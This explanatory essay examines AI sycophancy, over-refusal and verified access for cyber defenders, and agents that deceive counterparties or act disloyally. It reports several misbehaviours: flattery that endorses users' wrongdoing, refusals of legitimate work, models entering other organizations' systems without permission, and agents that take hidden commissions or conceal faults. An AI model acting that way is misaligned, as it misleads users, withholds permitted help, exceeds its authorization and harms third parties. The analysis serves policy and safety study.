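OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later committed to blocking launches over personality or honesty problems even when user trials look good.

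The training went wrong as the model of present bias would predict. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI still reversed the change within days, so some kinds of flattery must be bad for business. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests which kinds. People who saw a chatbot as obsequious tended to trust it less, and those who saw it as excited tended to trust it more, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. These are only correlations, but if customers react this way, competition will get rid of fawning and leave uncritical agreement in place.

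In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested that the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. Some had come to rely on it as a companion, and others simply preferred its writing. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, over further protests, when by the company's count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. The protests show that a company can lose goodwill by taking away a model that people are attached to, whatever its reasons. The protesters weren't asking for the April update, which was long gone, so their attachment doesn't show that they wanted to be flattered.

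### Experiments on flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. One set of prompts was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

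The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot about a real conflict from their lives. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

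Many participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair. Changing its tone from warm to machine-like did not change its effect on their judgment, nor did telling them that a human had written the reply. Some of the harm fell on other people. When participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

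The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared a model that sided with the user to one that sided against them, so some of the difference in results may come from the criticism instead of the flattery. People may also have preferred the sycophantic model because the other one criticized them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

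*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral version, using a second pass of the model to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies. In the longest of its five studies, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with an assigned chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks or, as a control group, used none. Afterward, users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. However, they spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

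These effects are small. The researchers chose topics where uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects would grow or fade.

In another of the studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They chose it mainly because they felt it understood them, and were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. But when Ibrahim and colleagues asked a separate group, people considered emotional support and validation much more important from someone close to them than from an AI system. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing a conflict between what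 people want on reflection and what they choose in the moment. It isn't proof, because the groups were different people, and someone can want validation mostly from friends and still be glad to get it from a chatbot.

### Dependence, delusion and self-harm

The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot use they assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may just talk to chatbots more. *Characterizing the spiral* cites a similarly ambiguous finding that conversations last longer when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions. The endorsement may keep people talking, or people with the strongest delusions may both talk longer and draw more endorsement. If the endorsement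 does keep them talking, a seller that measures success by time spent has a reason not to fix the problem.

Average effects may also be a poor guide to what happens to the few users in serious danger, who are the subject of the lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They say that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, it answered that Raine had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken terms that forbid using it for self-harm. Seven more parties sued that November.

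By June 2026, OpenAI faced 18 similar suits from families in a coordinated California proceeding, according to plaintiff's lawyers quoted in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (Hamit, 2026). Florida had also sued OpenAI, and Google faced a similar case over its Gemini chatbot. On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five private complaints in the same week. Three of the October suits, described in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), concern a 15-year-old who died by suicide and two people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. These are all allegations, and a court would have to decide how much of the harm the chatbot caused.

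Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with them in November 2025. A mother had sued the company in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle her case and several others. Teenagers had wanted those conversations, so customer demand was unlikely to end them.

Lawsuits can work here partly because the evidence is unusually good. The families often have transcripts, so they know which chatbot was involved and what it wrote. The plaintiffs are also mostly users or their relatives. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes one exception, a suit over a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself. The suit claims that ChatGPT worsened his mental health crisis. If so, a refusal to reinforce his delusions would have protected a third party as well as the user.

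### Rules for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from encouraging suicide and for referring users in danger to crisis services. They must tell users that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

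China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Regulators' December 2025 draft went further than California's law. It proposed requiring companies to remind all users to take a break after two hours, get guardians' consent before minors could use chatbots for emotional companionship, and have a human take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. It also forbade companies to make addiction or replacing human company a design goal.

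Such rules matter for competition because they bind every seller. A company that voluntarily interrupts a lonely user with reminders may lose him to a rival that doesn't, but not if the rival has to interrupt him too. It is less clear whether the reminders help, since a user can dismiss one with a single tap.

### Who decides what users would want

The formula for present bias describes a conflict between the preferences a user has before a conversation and those she has during it. It doesn't prove that the earlier preferences are right. Someone who resolves on Monday to hear only hard truths may have misjudged how badly she would need comfort on Thursday, after a funeral. If a company overrides her request on Thursday, it is relying on its own guess about her considered interest. That guess could also be wrong, or the company could pass off its own moral views as hers.

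Users disagree about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) classified online discussions of ChatGPT and found positive feelings about its sycophancy in about 10% and serious concerns in about 9.5%. Some who liked it considered it therapeutic. A letter to *Science* about the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), warned that less sycophantic systems might also seem less empathetic. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single human standard fits, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

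The objection that these constraints are paternalistic is strongest against limits on ordinary flattery, where the measured harm is small and users can recover from bad advice. It is much weaker against refusing to encourage suicide, because death is irreversible and many people who survive a suicidal crisis are later glad they did.

One way to respect users' judgment is to let them bind themselves. The novelist could tell her chatbot on Monday to criticize every chapter and to ignore any request to stop until the following day. OpenAI promised after the rollback to give users more control and a choice of default personalities. But a setting she can change mid-conversation doesn't bind her, and only people who foresee their own weakness will ask for a stricter one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from the popularity of the sycophantic chatbot that a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough.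 But their participants chose just after talking to three unlabelled chatbots, when present bias should be strongest. People might choose differently if the styles were clearly labelled and they had to pick one a week in advance, with no easy way to switch.

Defaults require less foresight from users. A company has to pick some default personality, and many people never change it, so a candid default would protect them while leaving everyone else free to choose flattery. Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions works this way and has greatly increased saving. But a user who prefers a more flattering chatbot can open another app in seconds, while an employee can't easily move to a rival pension scheme.

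Companies could also ask users a month later whether they were glad they got the advice. OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in training. In the example, this would count the $5 of later benefit. But flattery can distort the later answer too. In the three-week study, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one throughout, and felt more understood by it over time. A user who never apologized to his sister because a chatbot took his side may still be satisfied with it a year later. Asking him whether they are speaking again would be more informative, but also more intrusive. Counting how many users return is easier, but it doesn't distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones, who return just as reliably.

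### When someone else pays

The market supplies candour more readily when the payer isn't the user. If the novelist's publisher pays for her software, it gains from a better book but doesn't enjoy the praise, so it values candour at $5 and flattery at nothing. If all buyers were like this, the candid product would reach 73% of the market in five years, compared with 60% if novelists bought software for themselves after careful reflection. Employers are in a similar position because they bear the consequences when an assistant approves an employee's faulty forecast.

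Schools also have a reason to pay for less sycophantic AI tutors. In *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, learners who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic also reported more dependence on it and less autonomy, while those who felt it challenged them reported the reverse. The study can't show which came first, but a school that believes sycophancy causes these effects would prefer a tutor that points out mistakes.

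Someone who buys an AI system for another person and doesn't share the user's pleasure in it may not share her distress either. A publisher might buy a writer an AI critic so harsh that she would reject it even on reflection, just as an employer might buy software that monitors its staff.

Parents care more about the user than employers do, but they often don't choose the product. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and the timing suggests the lawsuit influenced the decision more than demand from parents did. The controls work only if a teenager links an account to a parent's, and the teenager can open another account on a free chatbot without a parent knowing.

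## Misuse refusals and verified access

A limit on flattery may irritate a user but still benefit her, whereas a misuse refusal usually protects only other people. When a chatbot declines to write software that steals passwords, an honest user gains nothing directly because she was never going to steal any. Sometimes the chatbot refuses her legitimate requests by mistake. A security engineer testing her own company's login page needs much the same help as a thief trying to get past it, and the chatbot usually has only the request to tell them apart.

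Sellers can make fewer of these mistakes through verified access, in which they check a customer's identity or purpose and then apply fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic built such programmes in 2026, mainly for people who defend computer systems.

### Rare misuse and frequent mistakes

Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 requests in a sensitive field, and 100 of them are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It therefore stops 95 malicious requests and 9,999 honest ones, or about 105 honest requests for each malicious one. (These figures are invented.)

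The filter correctly allows 99% of honest requests, but there are so many honest requests that the 1% it blocks far outnumber the malicious ones. Catching more malicious requests would barely help, since a filter that caught all 100 would still block 100 honest requests for each malicious one. Blocking fewer honest requests would help much more.

If verified users send 80% of the honest requests and the company exempts them from the filter, the filter examines only 199,980 honest requests and stops about 2,000. It still stops 95 malicious requests, provided that none come from verified accounts. That is about 21 honest requests stopped for each malicious one.

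In the earlier market-share example, the misuse filter cost $3 a quarter per customer. If $2 of that came from over-refusal, the exemption would cut the total to $1.40 and the break-even share from 30% to 14%, not counting the cost of verifying people.

Over-refusal can also harm outsiders, which the simple model left out. In a field like computer security, a crude filter can do them more harm than good. If a chatbot won't help an engineer find a flaw in a hospital's software, the patients are less safe. Suppose that stopping a malicious request prevents $50,000 of harm to outsiders on average, while stopping an honest one causes them $1,000 of harm because some flaw goes unrepaired for longer. If the filter stops 105 honest requests for each malicious one, it causes outsiders $105,000 of harm for every $50,000 it prevents. If it stops only 21, the harm it causes falls to $21,000 and the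 filter is worth having.

### Measurements of over-refusal

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a program written in Python. A model that has learned to avoid violence may react to the word "kill". *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two of the standard sets of such prompts: XSTest, with 250 safe prompts written by hand, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic.

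Leading models now handle most harmless requests that resemble misuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between models. However, the study recorded blocks by companies' separate filters apart from the models' own refusals, so a model can pass these tests even if a company's filter still blocks honest customers.

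Models that take spoken input do worse. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless spoken requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The researchers chose harmless requests that sounded harmful, so these models would refuse far less often in ordinary conversation. Some models also had trouble accepting harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones.

An honest user who tries to avoid a refusal by explaining that she is a police officer or a licensed security tester may make one more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that a court or law office could run on its own computers, and found that appeals to legal authority made them refuse more often. It cites another 2026 study that found the same for stated authorization in cybersecurity. Perhaps the models have learned to associate such claims with lying. Any impostor can type such a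 claim, but passing an identity check is harder.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it estimated that the new safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate differed greatly between customers because the safeguards covered most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist might encounter them every day while a novelist might never notice them.

Anthropic also sells the same model with different safeguards under two names, so the alignment tax can be measured unusually directly. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1, the version for general sale, scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, while the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9%. The safeguards seem to prevent the model from completing about 8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, though some of the gap could be chance. The previous model, Fable 5, scored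 42.0% with its own safeguards on. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was nearly three times as large as the apparent loss from the safeguards, so a company with a strong enough model can keep strict safeguards for a while and still offer customers a better model than its last one.

### Evidence that refusals lose customers

The usual historical example is DALL·E 2, which fewer people adopted than its less restricted rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. As Leike warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, this is only a correlation, and there are other obvious explanations. DALL·E 2 had a waiting list until September 2022, while anyone with a suitable computer could download Stable Diffusion for free from August of that year. Programmers could also adapt Stable Diffusion. It would probably have spread faster even if both products had refused the same requests.

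More recent evidence comes from customers' efforts to avoid refusals. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, so switching between them would not have helped much. Thousands of security professionals have since gone through OpenAI's checks to get a less restricted service, which suggests that refusals were a substantial burden. But these customers, whom refusals affect most, stayed with OpenAI. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many customers have left an AI company because of over-refusal.

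Complaints have at least changed products. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, it presented the new version as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

Building the safeguards also took time. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned a broad release of Mythos for February 2026 and delayed it by four months to strengthen its defences against misuse. Four months is a long time in this market, but the delay evidently wasn't ruinous, since Anthropic still had the strongest model on many tests when it did release one. A company with a smaller lead might not have risked it.

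### OpenAI's programmes for defenders

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals, while a few selected organizations received more permissive models. OpenAI said members still had to follow rules against stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission. The company later added more tiers and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had adapted for security work, for customers in the highest tiers. It also gave the model to an American and a British government institute so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

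In August, OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a larger one called Daybreak, into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters around OpenAI's general models. It is meant for most defenders, who look for flaws in code, analyse malware or respond to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security. It is for people whose authorized work includes attacking systems to test them or writing programs that exploit flaws.

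Both tiers accept individuals as well as organizations. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires them to attest that their work is authorized, restricts what they may use the models for, and monitors them. Since 1 September it has also required individual members to log in with hardware security keys, physical devices that an attacker can't copy remotely.

OpenAI tested how often its models would complete advanced security requests, such as getting past a login system.

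| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general sale | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* says the magazine could not independently verify these figures. The figures also don't measure over-refusal exactly, because many of the requests would be dangerous if they came from the wrong person.

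The first two rows differ little because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself learned to refuse such requests, so removing the separate filters changed almost nothing on this test. OpenAI had to train another model to change that. This supports the earlier suggestion that a seller can easily switch off a separate filter but may find trained habits expensive to remove. The trained refusals help protect outsiders, because someone who steals a Blue account gets little extra help with the most dangerous tasks. They also mean that verification gives honest Blue members less than they may have hoped.

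OpenAI then restricted the security functions of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that the company had paused Astra a month before releasing it in September. The public version refuses advanced security requests, and OpenAI planned to relax the safeguards for approved defenders through Daybreak.

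On 5 November OpenAI announced another restricted model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, releasing it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, OpenAI used the model to find at least 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. It also spent $1.2 million using the model to prepare patches for 948 possible flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The case for checking who uses such a model is that it could presumably do something similar for attackers.

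### One Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview to a closed group, the members of Project Glasswing, which are organizations that secure widely used software. By early June, the project had about 200 members in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

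Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed that month. When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the customer is told about the switch. A customer who gets a slightly worse answer is probably less annoyed than one who gets none, so this design makes false alarms less of a problem as well as allowing exemptions. Anthropic charges the same price for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so approved customers must complete paperwork to get the extra freedom but don't pay more for it.

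Anthropic narrowed the filters in September with Fable 5.1. Customers may now use the generally available model to find flaws in software but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic expected its security filters to intervene about 60% less often in programming sessions. Its biology filters reacted 85% less often to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Some of the expected drop in security interventions came from permitting work that the filters used to block, rather than from recognizing attackers better. Still, if a company cut false alarms by 60% and also exempted 80% of honest requests, the ratio in the worked example would fall from 105 to about 8.

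On 6 October, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to more security teams through three tiers of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, sets out the conditions. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Only organizations can apply for Red Team Access, which covers simulated attacks. The third tier, Specialized Access, has the fewest restrictions and the strictest checks on identity and security. Defense Access members had until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins.

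A parallel programme admits life scientists, whom Fable's biology filters affect most. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September.

Both companies have attracted members, but the figures are rough. OpenAI mentions only "thousands" of security professionals. Some members of Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The members counted these themselves, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many were serious or how many have been fixed. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it rejects, which would help show how strict their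 checks are.

Some members are far from the centre of the security industry. One is signageOS, whose software runs more than 180,000 connected screens and similar devices (invidis, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). Another is Interact Software, which makes office intranets. It announced its admission in *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) and told customers that the model would help protect their information. These firms are using membership as advertising. Anthropic restricted Mythos to protect outsiders, and the restriction has made access a mark of distinction that some buyers value. Anthropic therefore gets a small commercial reward for a constraint that would otherwise only cost it sales.

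### Dishonest customers and stolen accounts

Exempting verified users is safe only if few of them are malicious. Suppose 10 of the 100 malicious requests in the worked example come from verified accounts, either because the owner is dishonest or because someone has stolen the account. All 10 get through, along with 5% of the other 90, so the company misses 14.5 malicious requests instead of 5. Those 10 may also be the most harmful, since verified accounts can use the models that are best at attacking computers.

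A company can reduce this risk with security keys, which make accounts harder to steal, and with monitoring, which may reveal members who misuse the service. An attestation gives the company grounds to expel or sue those members. These measures would not reliably stop a foreign spy who is actually employed at a legitimate security firm. But he would have to risk exposure, and he could be one of a few thousand monitored members rather than one of many millions of unchecked users.

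Verifying the customer also doesn't guarantee that the model will do only what the customer asked. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. In the summer of 2026, its models broke into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI has since encouraged Daybreak members to let an automated reviewer check an agent's riskier actions, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set.

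Identity checks help only when the same request can be legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. They would not help with sexual images of a real person who hasn't consented, because no customer has a legitimate use for those. They also would not settle a dispute over military use, where the seller knows who the customer is but objects to the purpose.

### Privacy and exclusion

A customer who joins a verification programme gives up some privacy, because the seller learns who she is and can connect her name to what she asks. Anthropic's programme for security professionals also requires data retention, which many of its business customers had resisted for Fable 5. So the customers Anthropic trusts with its least restricted models have to accept more monitoring than a bank that uses the ordinary version under the newer privacy arrangements. From outsiders' point of view, this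 makes sense, since the monitoring replaces some of the filters.

Security researchers have particular reasons to dislike having their conversations stored. The conversations may describe unpatched flaws, which would make them very valuable to a thief. Forrester also warned in June that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. A researcher who studies government spyware, for example, might not want to apply for verified access.

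Others may be unable to get verified access. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that it favours companies that can afford demanding compliance contracts. Those companies depend on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, but its maintainers often have no security budget. The maintainers may receive a flood of reports from other people's AI tools without having such tools themselves.

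Both companies have tried to answer this objection. They admit individuals to at least some tiers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic (2026) has begun offering open-source projects free regular scans by its strongest models. OpenAI also lets approved security firms use its restricted models on behalf of clients, so a company without its own specialists can benefit indirectly.

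These measures help with finding flaws, which may no longer be the hardest part. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic expects confirming reported flaws to increasingly become the bottleneck. A volunteer who maintains a popular program might reasonably prefer a paid assistant to more reports.

Nationality is also a barrier to access. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations and said it was working with the US government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. A hospital in Kenya runs much of the same software as one in Ohio, and the same attackers can reach both.

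### Rivals and models that check nobody

A refusal protects outsiders only to the extent that the attacker can't get equivalent help elsewhere. The most obvious alternative is an open-weight model, whose internal numbers (its weights) the developer has published so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer can't check who uses it, and users can remove its safeguards. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models.

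This weakens the case for a strict filter. Suppose an attacker the filter blocks can do 70% as much damage with an open-weight model. The filter then prevents only 30% of the harm, so its benefit to outsiders in the earlier example falls from $10 to $3 per customer, while the nuisance to honest customers stays the same. With a cost of $3, the filter would break even only if the company counted all of that benefit.

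The loss is smaller where the restricted model is far ahead of open-weight models. If no open-weight model can find the flaws that Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber can, an attacker has no good substitute, and withholding the model prevents most of the harm. This is a reason to concentrate restrictions on the newest abilities and relax them as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 users look for flaws, but not write exploits, is consistent with this, although the company explained it mainly as a way to help defenders.

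Verified access also has a benefit that lasts after a substitute model becomes available. If defenders use a restricted model to repair a flaw in Linux this year, an attacker can't exploit that flaw next year with any model, at least on computers with the repair installed. Refusing attackers only delays them, but the delay gives defenders time to make repairs. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders work, and Anthropic conceded in October that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

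A commercial rival could also shorten the delay by selling access without checking its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted broadly similar restrictions, so neither can easily win security customers by being much more lenient. A third company with an equally strong model could try, and it would attract criminals as well as honest researchers who are tired of application forms. It might earn good money from both groups until someone traced an attack to it or a government intervened.

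Rivals can also copy a restricted model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Amodei said this doesn't worry him much as a commercial threat, and he is more concerned that a copy could have the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic says distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and it has made Fable 5.1 harder to copy. But if a distiller publishes the weights of a successful copy, Anthropic can't recall them, and its checks on its own customers no longer limit who has those abilities.

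## Agents loyal to their users and the people they deal with

A chatbot that refuses to write a phishing email protects someone it would never have contacted. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping, booking and bargaining, often deal with outsiders directly. An agent selling a user's car, for example, writes the messages to potential buyers, including any lies.

In the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, the principal is the person an agent acts for. The counterparty is the other party to the deal. An AI agent's principal is usually its user, but a shop's AI sales agent acts for the shop, even though customers type to it.

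Counterparties are outsiders, but they can decline to trade. Most outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with a hard hood, have no such choice.

### Whose goals an agent serves

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and co-author Avital Balwit distinguish two meanings of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects.

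In one of their examples, a developer wants a program that screens job applicants without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what the developer wanted. Another developer builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network for longer, as he intended, so direct alignment succeeds. Social alignment fails because the system also makes users more politically polarized, and he leaves it running.

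Better engineering could fix the screening program, but the recommendation system already works as designed, so fixing it requires changing what its operator wants or is allowed to do. Competition encourages direct alignment, even when that means an agent lies skilfully for its user.

Kolt argues that aligning one agent with one person is too narrow a goal, even if nobody misuses the agent. An agent that faithfully runs an online business might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy goods whose production badly damages the environment. He wants agents to promote a wider range of interests, and notes that the law already requires some trustees to treat several beneficiaries impartially.

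The comparison with trustees works poorly for bargaining. A trustee works for all the beneficiaries, but a car's seller and buyer want opposite things, and few sellers would pay for an agent that bargained partly for the buyer. Kolt doesn't claim to have settled whose interests an agent should serve, or how to weigh them.

He also considers two agents from the same company bargaining with each other for different customers. The company gains little by letting its agents lie, because the victim is a customer too. If it supplies 60% of agents and people trade at random, about 60% of the people its agents deceive will be its own customers. Unlike a small company, a dominant one may therefore have a commercial reason to forbid lying, provided that the victims find out and blame the company.

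### Loyalty within the law

Agents can also betray their own users. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe an agent that must buy a phonograph for less than $450. One seller offers the model for $300, but the agent buys it from another for $350 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may be delighted to have saved $100 and never learn that he could have saved $150.

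Under agency law, a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for the principal's benefit. Desai and Riedl point out that AI companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but that these goals don't rule out such conflicts of interest. OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 required its models to give priority to the platform's instructions, then to those of the developer who built the product, and then to the user's. Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents to be loyal and to disclose whether they are acting for someone.

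Loyalty is a buyer-protecting constraint, so competition should encourage it. But the phonograph's owner can't see the offers his agent ignored, which makes loyalty a credence good, and a disloyal agent that earns commissions can undercut a loyal one on price.

Desai and Riedl would keep the existing protections for society, so loyalty would not justify breaking the law for a user. Riedl and Desai (2025) state outright in a shorter companion paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, that a principal's authority never overrides the law. Their account of agency law also suggests why principals should accept limits on what agents do for them. If principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones, third parties could never rely on an agent, and having one would be of little use.

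*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on users who want their agents to break the law. It contrasts law-following agents, which refuse illegal instructions, with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the principal. A henchman would avoid most crimes that the police could easily trace, just as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit.

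Human agents have reasons to refuse unlawful instructions, since they have no duty to obey them and are personally liable if they do. Software doesn't fear fines or prison, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build AI agents that refuse such instructions, and want the law to impose duties directly on those agents. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies these legal duties as the proposal's central innovation, because the agents would have them without the full rights of a legal person.

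O'Keefe and colleagues write that, from the principal's point of view, "every inherent law-following constraint is a tax on the principal's goals". They expect some people to choose henchmen if companies sell them and the law does little to stop it. They are most confident about requiring law-following agents in government. For private companies, they worry that compulsory approval before release could restrict innovation and personal liberty. They suggest a milder option, which is to make developers disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

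An agent that follows the law could still do a good deal of harm. In many places, a private seller may keep quiet about a car's faults but may not lie about them. A seller's law-following agent could stay silent about a failing gearbox unless the buyer asked, while an agent with a broader duty of honesty would mention it.

### A used car with a hidden fault

Suppose a certain model of used car is worth $8,000 in good condition and $6,000 with a faulty gearbox, and one car in five has the fault. A user whose car is faulty asks an agent to sell it. If the agent discloses the fault, she gets $6,000. If it tells a trusting purchaser that the car is sound, she gets $8,000. Permission to deceive is worth $2,000 to her and costs the purchaser $2,000. (These figures are invented.)

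Deceiving the buyer about a car's gearbox creates nothing of value, and it makes society worse off if the gearbox fails on a motorway. But the seller chooses her own agent, and if she cares only about money and expects no consequences, she prefers one that will lie.

If many agents lie, car buyers judge each car by the average, as in Akerlof's model, and pay less for any car that an agent describes as sound. The table shows what happens if car buyers know how common lying is but can't tell which agents lie.

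| Faulty cars whose agents conceal the fault | Price of a car described as sound | Gain from concealing | Loss to the owner of a sound car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $8,000 | $2,000 | Almost nothing |
| Half | $7,778 | $1,778 | $222 |
| All | $7,600 | $1,600 | $400 |

When every agent conceals faults, buyers pay a fair price on average, and the liars gain at the expense of honest sellers with sound cars. Someone who chose an agent before knowing whether her car was sound would gain nothing on average from letting it lie, since a 20% chance of gaining $1,600 offsets an 80% chance of losing $400. But once she knows the gearbox is faulty, she still gains $1,600 by lying, so no user has a reason to be the first to stop.

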